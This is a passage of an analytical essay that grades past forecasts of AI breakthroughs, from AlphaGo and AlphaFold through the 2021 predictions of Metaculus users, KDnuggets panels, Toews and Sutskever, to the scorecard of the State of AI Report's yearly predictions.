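Forecasters had done a cleaner exercise with AlphaGo. One of the first questions on Metaculus asked whether an AI would beat a top human Go player in 2016. The median forecast was around 30% until DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion. It then rose to 90%. A separate question on the match against Lee Sedol stood at 64% beforehand, well above the 20% or so that superforecasters gave. AlphaGo won, which gives these scores:

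| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats a top player in 2016, before the Fan Hui news | 30% | 0.49 |
| The same, after the news | 90% | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, Metaculus | 64% | 0.13 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, superforecasters | about 20% | 0.64 |

The 30% forecast scored worse than a 50% forecast would have. But most of the later improvement in the score, to 0.01, came from news. AlphaGo had played Fan in October 2015, about three months before DeepMind announced the result, so for a while people were giving 30% to an event when much of the progress towards it had already been made. Demis Hassabis had also hinted at a breakthrough in Go before the question opened, so people had some evidence even when they gave 30%.

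Outsiders trying to predict breakthroughs often have to guess what laboratories have already done as well as what they will do. A sudden rise in a community prediction may mean only that somebody has published a result.

A forecaster using only the trend in Go programs might reasonably have given 2016 a chance not far from Metaculus' 30%. Christiano thought AlphaGo was close to schedule, and the date can be estimated from figures in the discussion he published in 2021 with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who researches when advanced AI might arrive. Christiano put the best humans one or two stones above the first AlphaGo, and so five to seven above the programs of 2012. At the old rate of a stone a year, programs would have caught up between 2017 and 2019.

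Christiano attributed about one stone of AlphaGo's gain to the extra computing power it used during play. He also thought people gave too much weight to experts who had forecast Go badly, because an expert's surprise may reveal more about the expert than about the technology.

Yudkowsky doubted the chart's starting point, because the programs of 2012 might have earned their amateur rank only under favourable conditions, such as particular time limits. In that case, AlphaGo's jump was larger than the chart suggests. He also considered going from strong amateur to top professional in four years an enormous leap, however many stones it amounted to. His doubt about the rank is reasonable, but he offered no better figures, and Christiano's chart would have been off by only one to three years. The trend view fits the first AlphaGo fairly well, but not its much stronger successor.

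### A tally of surprises

The 2022 essay on Metaculus tried to judge the site's record more broadly. It started from a tweet in which Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, listed tasks that people had once considered very hard for AI. The essay reviewed users' forecasts for each task and added several tasks that AI had not yet mastered.

| Field | Surprised? | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | No | A score of 90 by 2031 looked almost certain |
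| Image generation | Kind of | The expected date of a comic credited to AI in a Japanese magazine kept moving closer |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Yes | When AI beat a professional in January 2019, users still expected to wait six months |
| Poker with three or more players | No | Users had been unsure in 2016, and nobody asked again before AI succeeded |
| Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | No | The organisers cancelled the competitions |
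| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Probably not | The expected date had passed without success |
| Physical tasks | Too early to say | Questions still open |
| School tests | Too early to say | Questions still open |
| Programming | Yes | Users expected AI to write code soon, and it came sooner |

Users were surprised in three of nine fields, if "kind of" counts as a surprise. The author warns against quoting that fraction, because many of the questions were poor stand-ins for the field and the author had not decided in advance how large an error would count as a surprise. For image generation, the author counted any move of the expected date towards the present as a surprise, and calls this extremely simplistic.

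The essay also looked mainly for advances that came early. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by delays about as often as by early advances, and *Montezuma's Revenge* was about two and a half years late at the time. The essay still concluded that people should prepare for sudden advances, since users had clearly been surprised at least twice.

Three of the "no" verdicts are weaker than they look. Poker and the pronoun puzzles got a "no" because no suitable forecast was open when the advance came. For protein folding, the author reasoned that users could no longer be surprised by the time Metaculus posted a question. Yet a question with a 2031 deadline was open when AlphaFold 2 arrived a decade early. The table also has no row for writing text. An account of which milestones had surprised Metaculus users left out GPT-3, presumably because the site had no good forecast to check.

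### The CASP15 miss

After AlphaFold 2, forecasters made the opposite mistake. In December 2021, Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) asked about the next contest, CASP15, in 2022. The community prediction from 127 forecasters was 90%. The question resolved no, giving a Brier score of 0.81, equal to the total for 81 correct forecasts at 90%.

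DeepMind had not entered. It was in a strong position to win, but it had already shown what AlphaFold could do and had released the code in July 2021, five months before the question opened. To justify 90%, forecasters needed to be about 95% sure that an Alphabet company would enter and about 95% sure that it would win if it did. They seem to have thought mostly about whether it would win. Whether it would enter had little to do with AI progress, and DeepMind's two consecutive entries were weak evidence that it would enter again.

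The forecasters were right about the technology. The most successful teams at CASP15 built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Yang Zhang, whose group came second in 2018, says in the article that everyone is using it. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* cites a comparison in which AlphaFold 2, on its default settings, still clearly beat other automatic methods. The same forecasters would have looked very good if they had been asked whether the winner would use AlphaFold. One miss at 90% also does not show poor calibration, since a tenth of such forecasts ought to fail.

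Specialists were better at forecasting what would improve next. In 2021 Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported only small gains in predicting how several proteins fit together, but they expected more progress at the next contest, CASP15, partly because one group had begun to apply deep learning. The main score for the contacts between proteins almost doubled at CASP15, according to CASP's figures. They had correctly forecast a large advance in a specific field within two years.

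Structure prediction for single proteins had much less room for another leap. A repeat of AlphaFold 2's 28-point gain on the hardest proteins would have meant a score of 115 in 2022, on a scale that stops at 100. Five years after AlphaFold 2's publication, Couteiral observes in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that, unlike many major discoveries, it did not start a run of ever larger improvements.

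## What was predicted for 2021 and what the year brought

AlphaFold 2 left little room for another leap on single proteins, but a forecaster in December 2020 could estimate the chance of a leap somewhere in AI without knowing where it would come from. The simplest forecast starts with how often such results had occurred before. The nine years from 2012 to 2020 are a natural period to count, because AlexNet began the run of deep learning successes in 2012.

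### A base rate for December 2020

If large results arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ). Four results in nine years give a rate of 0.44 and a chance of about 36%. Deciding which results count as large is harder than doing this calculation.

| Results counted, 2012–2020 | Number | Chance of at least one in 2021 | Chance of two or more |
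|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, AlphaGo | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| The same, plus GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 | 4 | 36% | 7% |
| The same, plus AlphaGo Zero | 5 | 43% | 11% |
| The same, plus DeepMind's Atari player, generative adversarial networks and the transformer | 8 | 59% | 22% |

(The Atari player learned video games from the pixels on the screen. Generative adversarial networks are pairs of networks that learn to make realistic images by competing with each other.)

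The first row would suit someone who agreed with Brooks that AI had reached no big milestones in 2020. The second fits the view of a Stanford scientist who, in Stanford HAI's *AI has sped biological discovery cracking mystery proteins*, compared AlphaFold 2 to the 2012 advance in image recognition. Few results are that large. The last column matters because 2020 brought two such results, so another year would need two to match it.

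The choice of period also affects the estimate. A count that starts with AlexNet and ends with AlphaFold 2 has a big result at each end, which makes such results look more frequent than they are. From 2013 to 2019, the four-item list has only AlphaGo, and one result in seven years gives a 13% chance of at least one in a given year. But AI had far more money and researchers by 2020 than in 2012, and the last five years of the period contain three of the four results, which gives 45%. Even with an agreed list and period, four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 1.14 results a year, which corresponds to a chance of 11% to 68%.

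A sensible forecast would have given about a 40% chance of at least one comparable result in 2021 and about a 10% chance of two. The 40% is well above the 10% that AI Impacts' historical rate gives for a hundred benchmarks, because this list includes results that were influential or astonishing without being a century ahead of a trend.

### Eight predictions and their grades

Year-end forecasts usually list specific events instead, without probabilities. Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, two investors who publish the yearly State of AI Report, made eight such predictions in the autumn of 2020. A year later, in *State of AI Report* (2021), they graded five as correct, one as partly correct and two as wrong. Outsiders had expected slightly fewer to be correct. The median forecast of 31 users in Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) was four.

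| Prediction | Their grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The first dense model with 10 trillion parameters | Yes | Microsoft showed that it could train models of up to 32 trillion |
| Attention-based networks, such as transformers, take the lead in computer vision | Yes | Vision Transformers came first on ImageNet, a test of image recognition |
| A large company closes its AI laboratory | Sort of | Alibaba's fizzled out in a restructuring |
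| Chinese and European defence AI start-ups raise over $100 million | No | They raised less |
| A leading AI drug discovery start-up goes public or sells for over $1 billion | Yes | Recursion and Exscientia both went public |
| DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in structural biology and drug discovery beyond AlphaFold | Yes | AlphaFold 2 |
| Facebook makes a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality | No | Nothing major |
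| Nvidia does not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Yes | Regulators were still investigating in October 2021 |

The first "yes" is generous. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token, and Microsoft had demonstrated training software, not a finished model that anyone could use. Hogarth and Benaich themselves said it was unclear whether such models would learn anything better than existing ones did. (The wording in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) leaves out "dense", which makes the prediction easier to satisfy.)

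Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, called the Nvidia prediction half right because regulators had delayed the deal but not stopped it. Nvidia abandoned the deal four months later, so the prediction proved correct.

The AlphaFold 2 forecast helps little with the question about 2021, though it looks like the most impressive one anyone made that autumn because it named the laboratory and the field. DeepMind announced the result in November 2020, and CASP's assessors had seen AlphaFold 2's anonymous structure predictions by August, before Hogarth and Benaich published their forecast. AlphaFold 2 also satisfied only the structural biology half of the forecast, because it had not yet led to a drug.

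### What a panel of experts expected

The website KDnuggets asked specialists each December for the main developments of the past year and the trends they expected in the next. Nine people contributed to *AI, Analytics, Machine Learning, Data Science, Deep Learning Research Main Developments* (2020). The deadline was 30 November, the day DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2.

Daniel Tunkelang, a consultant, wrote that AI had continued to improve incrementally in 2020, then added a postscript saying that AlphaFold might turn out to be the year's biggest breakthrough. None of the other eight mentioned protein structure. KDnuggets' companion piece on technology, *Main 2020 Developments and Key 2021 Trends in AI, Data Science* (2020), noted that the AlphaFold news had arrived just after its cutoff.

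The research panel didn't agree about GPT-3 either, although it had been out for six months. Rachael Tatman, who worked on language technology at Rasa, considered it a straightforward extension of existing methods, at a scale that was impractical for nearly everyone. Ines Montani, a software developer, thought the year had brought consolidation rather than revolution. Dan Becker, who had founded an education site for data scientists, thought GPT-3 just missed being useful in practice. He expected GPT-4 to be much better and probably to be useful.

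Becker listed this under 2021, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Doug Laney, on the technology panel, expected digital assistants to become truly conversational during 2021, but most people did not use one that was until about two years later. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, to absorb a rival line of research before long, but that did not happen in 2021. These forecasts fit the view that predicted advances arrive late, though the first two correctly predicted the advances themselves.

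Other predictions were so vague that it is hard to name anything that could have happened in 2021 to prove them wrong. Tech Brew's *Last year, experts told us what to expect for 2021* (2022) called one forecast, that language technology would reach new heights, "spot-on". Its evidence was mostly commercial. The writing assistant Grammarly had become the country's tenth most valuable start-up, and three chatbot companies had raised about $440 million between them.

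### The trillion-parameter model

Rob Toews, a venture capitalist who writes a column for *Forbes*, made ten predictions in December 2020 and promised to grade them a year later. Only three are about research in the version that Consulting Point reposted. He expected a language model with over a trillion parameters. He also expected more than 10,000 papers on federated learning, a way to train models without collecting everyone's data in one place. Finally, he expected biology to gain momentum as the most important field for applying AI, and called this both his least measurable and his most important prediction.

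Toews's business predictions did badly. Neither Waymo nor its rival Cruise went public. No big chipmaker bought one of the AI chip start-ups he named. He also said a drug company would buy a leading AI drug discovery start-up for over $2 billion, and listed Recursion and Exscientia among the likely targets. Both went public instead, at valuations above $3 billion. Hogarth and Benaich had made much the same prediction but allowed for either a sale or a public listing, so theirs was correct.

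His trillion-parameter prediction came true within weeks. On 11 January 2021 Google published the Switch Transformer, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Toews had thought OpenAI would most likely get there first with GPT-4, though he named Google among the other candidates. The technology writer Mark van Rijmenam made the same forecast on KDnuggets' technology panel and correctly added that such models would probably stay in research at first. *10 AI predictions for 2022*, published by Radical Ventures, where Toews is a partner, lists the trillion-parameter prediction among his significant wins for 2021 and acknowledges some misses.

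This was a success for extrapolation, but an easy one. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, so reaching a trillion parameters required only another sixfold increase. The Switch Transformer also had a different design from GPT-3. Google divided most of the network into separate "experts" and sent each token to only one expert at a time, so most of the parameters were not used for any given token. Google had already trained a model of this general kind with 600 billion parameters in 2020. The largest dense language model that companies announced in 2021, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, so Toews would have been wrong if he had specified a dense model.

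Toews predicted a language model with more than 10 trillion parameters in 2022. Two months before he made that prediction, Hogarth and Benaich had counted the prediction of a 10-trillion-parameter model as fulfilled. The two claims can't both be right unless the forecasters meant different things by building a model.

Tom Davenport, a management professor on the technology panel, instead expected the popularity of large deep learning models to peak in 2021 because they were coming to need too much data and energy. In October of that year, Kahn reported that GPT-3's success had convinced a growing number of companies and governments to build very large language models of their own. Davenport was right that data and energy were a constraint, but he underestimated how much developers would spend to overcome it.

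### What OpenAI's chief scientist expected

The most specific correct forecast about a new ability came from an insider, Ilya Sutskever. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a short essay about the coming year, he wrote that language models would start to become aware of the visual world in 2021, and that the next generation would edit and generate images in response to text. On 5 January OpenAI announced two systems he had co-authored: CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and DALL-E, which generates images from descriptions.

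His predictions were less accurate when he was not describing work in progress. He hoped that processing images would help models understand text, but there was no clear demonstration of that in 2021. He expected the best models of 2021 to make those of 2020 look "dull and simple-minded", but at the end of the year most people who used a large language model were still using GPT-3 or a closely related model.

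Sutskever also described reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answers those people prefer. He thought it could make models more useful and trustworthy in 2021. OpenAI published its main results with the method in January 2022 and used it that November for ChatGPT, the biggest AI product of the next few years. Sutskever had picked out an important technique, but its effect came later than he suggested.

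In RE-WORK's *AI experts predict 2021 trends in machine learning deep learning*, a scientist at Amazon expected "continued interest" in systems that combine text, sound and images. This prediction was also correct, but it would have been even without DALL-E.

The best technical forecasts for 2021 predicted work that a laboratory had already finished, or nearly finished, when the forecaster wrote. DeepMind had AlphaFold 2 by the summer of 2020. Google published its first Vision Transformer in October, within weeks of the prediction about computer vision. CLIP, DALL-E and the Switch Transformer all came out in the first eleven days of January. Four data scientists who predicted on VentureBeat that transformers would dominate 2021 could already cite DALL-E as evidence. They also expected breakthroughs in how networks handle graphs, such as maps of friendships or molecules, and said there would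 undoubtedly be surprises.

### Long shots

In *Predictions For 2021*, the theoretical computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2021) set out to make surprising predictions. They forecast that work with AlphaFold would lead to a much faster guaranteed method for protein folding. Someone would then, as a result or independently, find a method for SAT fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a logical formula. The hypothesis is that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. Lipton guessed that 2^(√n log n) steps would be enough, and Regan guessed 2^(O(n / log n)).

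Two readers doubted that AlphaFold could help with such proofs, and Regan replied that long experience with large simulations can lead to theoretical ideas. A third reader asked whether machine learning had ever contributed an insight about worst-case running times. Nothing of the kind happened in 2021. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, nearly five years later than Lipton and Regan had predicted.

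They had also predicted a better method for factoring large numbers, and William Gasarch, another computer scientist, asked in the comments why that should happen in 2021 in particular. Someone replied that it has to happen in some year. Gasarch suggested a rule of thumb, the Lindy effect, by which a problem that has been open for *x* years can be expected to stay open for *x* more. One formula that fits this rule gives a chance of x / (x + y) that the problem will stay open for another *y* years. For a problem open for 30 years, the chance of a solution in the next year is then 1/31, or about 3%. Gasarch also saw an argument for the opposite conclusion, that after three decades of work the field might be one good idea away from a solution.

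### What laboratories produced in 2021

| Result | What it did | Who had named it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, January) | Learned from 400 million images with captions and could sort pictures into any categories described in words | Sutskever, in general terms |
| DALL-E (OpenAI, January) | Drew pictures from written descriptions | Sutskever |
| Switch Transformer (Google, January) | Predicted text with 1.6 trillion parameters, few of them active at once | Toews and van Rijmenam, by size |
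| Codex and Copilot (OpenAI and GitHub, summer) | Wrote short programs from descriptions and suggested code as programmers typed | None of these forecasters |
| RoseTTAFold (University of Washington, July) | Predicted protein structures almost as well as AlphaFold 2 | None, though Toews expected more from biology |
| AlphaFold code and database (DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, July) | Gave everyone the program and about 350,000 predicted structures | None, with the same qualification |
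| Gopher (DeepMind, December) | Beat earlier language models on 100 of 124 tests with 280 billion parameters | Many people expected larger language models |

Codex came closest to being a surprise. Jake Flomenberg, an investor on KDnuggets' technology panel, had mentioned that GPT-3 was already making it possible to write code, but he did not forecast a product.

CLIP made the largest jump on any benchmark. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. Few people had worked on this version of the test, and the best comparable result, from 2017, was 11.5%. Programs that did train on those examples had reached 76% by about 2015, and the best were at around 90% in 2021.

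Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval on its first try, while GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI had written the test for Codex, so there was no earlier trend to extrapolate. Extrapolating from model size would not have helped predict the result either, because Codex had only 12 billion parameters. The gain came from further training on public code from GitHub.

Gopher was 1.6 times the size of GPT-3 and scored 60% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 44%, although its loss was above DeepMind's own trend line. The Switch Transformer's main gain was speed, as it learned up to seven times faster than a comparable Google model that used the same amount of computing. RoseTTAFold was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but Hogarth and Benaich were impressed by how fast the ideas had spread. The Seattle team built it half a year after DeepMind's presentation, without detailed access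 to the method. AlphaFold 2 had needed several graphics processors for days to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed one pass through the network and could also model some complexes of several proteins.

The AlphaFold database was a much bigger step in the number of structures than in accuracy. *Huge protein structure database could transform biology* (Service, 2021) reported 350,000 predicted structures from humans and 20 other species that biologists often study. Laboratories were adding roughly 14,000 measured structures a year to the public archive, so the database held about 25 years' worth. But a predicted structure is not as good as a measured one. The predictions covered 98% of human proteins, though DeepMind was confident about the positions of only 58% of their amino acids.

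Codex and CLIP proved the most influential. Copilot showed that people would pay for a language model that helps them program, and coding became one of the main uses of AI. CLIP became a component of the image generators that caught the public's attention in 2022. Many leading language models later used the Switch Transformer's general approach of activating only some of the parameters at a time. Gopher had less influence because DeepMind surpassed it within four months with a smaller model, Chinchilla.

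There is less evidence about how much the year's advances surprised people. When Kahn asked Hogarth and Benaich in October 2021 for the year's most important developments, they mostly described trends: companies trusting AI with critical operations, China publishing more research, transformers spreading to new tasks, and everyone building large language models. Kahn reports them naming only two individual research results, AlphaFold 2 and ARES, a program for RNA structures. Metaculus users did underestimate how soon AI would write code. But no advance that year surprised specialists the way AlphaFold 2's score had, which left them wondering what to do with the rest of their careers.

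### The honours that went to 2020

In December 2021 the journal *Science* named AI-predicted protein structures its Breakthrough of the Year. Its account, reproduced in *“Science” Announces Its Breakthrough of the Year*, dates the first success with single proteins to a year earlier. Other lists also recognized advances late. For example, a post on 3M's blog about *MIT Technology Review*'s breakthroughs for 2021 includes GPT-3, which dates from May 2020.

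*Science* had a reason for the delay, since Covid-19 vaccines had topped its list for 2020, as Tabak (2022) recalls, writing as acting director of the US National Institutes of Health. DeepMind had also announced AlphaFold 2 only about two weeks before that list came out, when hardly anyone outside the company could use it. By the end of 2021 any researcher could run the code, and AlphaFold had helped to predict changes in the spike proteins of the Delta and Omicron variants. According to EMBL, the European laboratory that hosts the AlphaFold database, the number of predictions there had doubled since July and more than 310,000 people had used it. So *Science* was partly honouring something that happened in 2021, when a result that had amazed specialists became a tool others could use.

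A forecast of "a breakthrough in 2021" has to specify whether the date of discovery, publication, release or recognition counts. Three Vox journalists made forecasts for 2021, mostly about politics, health and the economy, but including one that an AI breakthrough would lead to a game-changing advance in biology. Metaculus turned their forecasts into a series of questions. AlphaFold 2 was a breakthrough from 2020 and the AlphaFold database an advance from 2021, so the forecast came true on one natural reading. If both the breakthrough and the advance had to happen in 2021, it is hard to say what would count. In *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right*, Matthews, Samuel and Piper (2021) stressed how much depends on careful wording.

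AlphaFold's research result came years earlier than specialists expected, but its database grew more slowly than DeepMind had promised. Harvard Health's *Breakthrough* reports that DeepMind planned to publish the shapes of half of 280 million nonhuman proteins, or 140 million structures, by the end of 2021. The database had only doubled since July, to about 700,000 structures, or half of one percent of the target. DeepMind published more than 200 million in July 2022, seven months late.

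### Results that grew in importance

Some of the year's technical papers looked minor at the time, and few people outside the field noticed them. In May 2021 OpenAI researchers showed that diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise step by step, could produce more realistic pictures than generative adversarial networks. In December a group in Germany published a way to do this with much less computing. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was built on the second method and used part of CLIP to interpret the user's words. It let anyone with a good home computer generate pictures from text.

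OpenAI also held back the full version of DALL-E in 2021, so the public saw selected examples and could not properly try the technology until DALL-E's successor came out in 2022. The research on image generation dates largely from 2021, but most people became aware of it in 2022.

A result can also look less important in hindsight. ARES learned to assess RNA structures from only 18 known molecules, then picked the best candidate for each of four others, outperforming human experts and rival methods. Hogarth and Benaich grouped it with AlphaFold 2, and Kahn wrote that both might transform large parts of biological research. But in the next rounds of CASP, deep learning still did no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures.

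Delayed recognition also distorts the base rate. In December 2017 few people would have ranked that year's transformer paper with AlexNet, though many would have by 2020. Any count made in December 2020 was therefore likely to give too low a rate, because it would leave out recent work whose importance was not yet clear. A forecaster can correct for this only by specifying when the forecast will be judged. Someone judging it five years after the end of 2021 could take into account what had happened to diffusion models and Codex since then.

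### Whether 2021 matched 2020

The argument that 2021 did bring breakthroughs on the scale of GPT-3 and AlphaFold depends mainly on influence. Within one year, AI systems became able to draw from descriptions, recognise things in pictures from their names alone and write working programs, and biologists got structures for almost every human protein. People now use descendants of Codex far more than they use GPT-3, which OpenAI has retired. If any new ability that later became enormously widely used counts as a breakthrough, then Codex qualifies, and CLIP and DALL-E together probably do too.

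The argument that 2021 brought no breakthrough on that scale is stronger on the other two tests. Codex and DALL-E both grew out of GPT-3, and RoseTTAFold and the database grew out of AlphaFold 2. CLIP made a large jump only on a neglected version of an old benchmark. Nielsen still considered AlphaFold 2 the biggest success of AI in science in May 2023, so in his view nothing from 2021 had overtaken it in that field. The juries that chose the breakthroughs of 2021 returned to advances from 2020.

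For a question that had to close on 31 December 2021, "no" is the better answer. A forecaster who had said 36% would then get a Brier score of 0.13, and one who had used the longer list and said 59% would get 0.35. If a judge in 2026 counted Codex as a breakthrough, the scores would be 0.41 and 0.17, and the second forecaster would have the better score. One year can't show which rate was right, and the forecasters' ranking depends on a judging rule that neither would have needed to state in December 2020.

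People who extrapolated did best in 2021. They got the size of language models right and could reasonably have expected steady improvement without a leap. Sceptics about dates were right about GPT-4, conversational assistants and the protein database. Codex, which none of these lists named, gives some support to Yudkowsky's view, but 2021 brought no clear break in an established trend of the kind he had in mind.

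## How accurate yearly prediction lists have been

One year is too short to show who forecasts well, but a few people have published and graded predictions every year. The longest such series is in the State of AI Report, which Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich wrote together until 2022 and Benaich has written alone since. Of the 69 forecasts they have graded from the 2018 to 2025 editions, including the eight for 2021, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits, which were broadly right but failed one of their conditions, count as half.

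| Edition | Score with half credit | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2019 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 69% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2021 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 45% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The scores show no clear trend, and they are not very precise. Turning one miss into a hit would raise a year's score by 10 to 17 points.

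Adding up the verdicts on the State of AI Report's scorecard by subject gives this:

| Subject | Forecasts | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Talent and software tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
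| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

Benaich did a similar count in July 2026, before the latest ten verdicts, and concluded that the report had a better record on technology and AI companies than on business deals and government decisions. The full record loosely fits that conclusion, but only four forecasts concern investment, and if one of the misses had been a hit, their record would match that of the safety forecasts.

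### Why forecasts missed

Benaich thinks the failed predictions were mostly right about the direction of events but wrong about the timing. In 2018 he and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. This did not happen within the year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2021 they predicted that Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a third pole of research on general intelligence. They marked that as a miss in 2022, though by 2026 few people would have disputed that Anthropic had become one. These cases fit the evidence from Brooks and Taylor that predicted advances tend to come late.

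In other cases, the predicted trend arrived but a different company led it. Benaich predicted in 2024 that Apple's research would speed up the spread of AI that runs on people's own devices. According to the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, small open models from other developers did that instead, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power its assistant, Siri. Benaich had taken good papers as a sign that Apple would ship a good product. Such a forecast also combines two claims, so if the trend has a 70% chance of arriving and the named company has a 70% chance of leading it, the whole forecast has only a 49% chance of being right.

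Benaich's forecast about humanoid robots was wrong for another reason. He expected investment to fade because the companies would struggle to find customers, but this assumed that investors would wait for evidence. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that investment roughly doubled in 2025, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The valuation of one company, Figure, rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months. Benaich still thinks his doubts about the product may prove right.

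### What a hit rate leaves out

Benaich and Hogarth grade their own predictions, and some of their verdicts are generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition network would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit because a Google model scored 89.5% against the best network's 90.9%, but that model had a fifth of the parameters rather than a tenth. They also predicted that AI systems using transformers to model their surroundings would surpass people in large, rich games, and counted that as a hit because two projects had made "progress in this direction".

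According to the website, nobody edits a forecast's wording after publication. But according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened one forecast. It had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models, and the new wording was "acquires or builds". The forecast is scored as a hit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the scoring was strict that year. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), he wrote that the authors could have got away with claiming seven out of ten instead of five.

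The forecasts also have no probabilities attached, so their calibration cannot be checked. If every forecast is treated as a claim of certainty and every partial hit as a failure, the Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as saying 50% each time. Benaich presumably does not mean the forecasts as certainties.

The biggest problem in judging the accuracy of these lists is deciding how difficult the forecasts were. Benaich argues that his shouldn't be compared with a coin flip because most are about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year. Readers disagree about how unlikely these events are. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called most of the ten forecasts in the 2025 edition "matters of course". Mowshowitz gave the same ten forecasts probabilities that add up to about three hits. There were two,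 plus the five partial hits. He had given the two hits probabilities of 15% and 40%. The forecast he considered most likely, at 80%, was about an AI film and was a partial hit.

To see why difficulty matters, take two invented lists of ten independent predictions. Both have a hit rate of 50%.

| | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance a well-informed outsider gives each event | 50% | 10% |
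| Hits the outsider expects | 5 | 1 |
| Actual hits | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least five hits if the outsider is right | 62% | 0.2% |

The easy list demonstrates no skill, but whoever wrote the hard list almost certainly knew something the outsider did not.

Rob Toews, the investor who had forecast a trillion-parameter model for 2021, also got half of his 2025 list right by his own count. Toews (2025) writes in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* that readers had been most scornful of his forecast that several serious efforts to put AI data centres in space would take shape. It was a good forecast, since Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin all took up the idea. But he also gave himself a point for predicting "major progress" on AI that builds better AI, which would have been hard to get wrong. He gave himself no point for a much more precise forecast, that robotaxis would win at least a tenth of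 the ride-hailing market in five American cities. By October Waymo had 24% in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, but only 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta.

### Predicted breakthroughs

By a rough count, 14 of the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts predict a notable research result, excluding forecasts about the size, cost or ranking of models. Eight were hits, two were partial hits and four were misses. This record looks less good when one considers how far away each result was when it was forecast.

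| Successful forecast | Edition | How close the result was |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind has a breakthrough in the video game StarCraft | 2018 | DeepMind had announced that it was working on the game |
| A Chinese laboratory makes a significant breakthrough | 2018 | The forecast named no result |
| Attention-based networks take the lead in computer vision | 2020 | Google published its Vision Transformer the same month |
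| DeepMind goes beyond AlphaFold | 2020 | DeepMind already had AlphaFold 2 |
| DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in the physical sciences | 2021 | The forecast named no result |
| Systems with transformer-based world models surpass people in rich games | 2021 | The authors gave a hit for partial progress |
| An open model surpasses OpenAI's o1 at reasoning | 2024 | OpenAI had released o1 the month before |
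| A conference or workshop accepts a paper by an "AI Scientist" | 2024 | Sakana AI had published a first version of such a system two months earlier |

The StarCraft prediction is the most impressive of these. Hogarth and Benaich named the laboratory, the game and the method, and about seven months later DeepMind's AlphaStar program beat a leading professional 5–0. Metaculus users still expected a longer wait at that point. But even here, Hogarth and Benaich knew which project to watch.

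Benaich considers the o1 forecast the hardest he got right, according to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. Mowshowitz called the forecast easy. The Chinese company DeepSeek fulfilled it in about three months with its R1 model.

The four misses were the Anthropic forecast and the predictions that a drug discovered with machine learning would succeed in trials, that Facebook would make a breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality, and that self-improving agents would far surpass earlier systems in a complex environment. None of these developments was close to completion when it was predicted.

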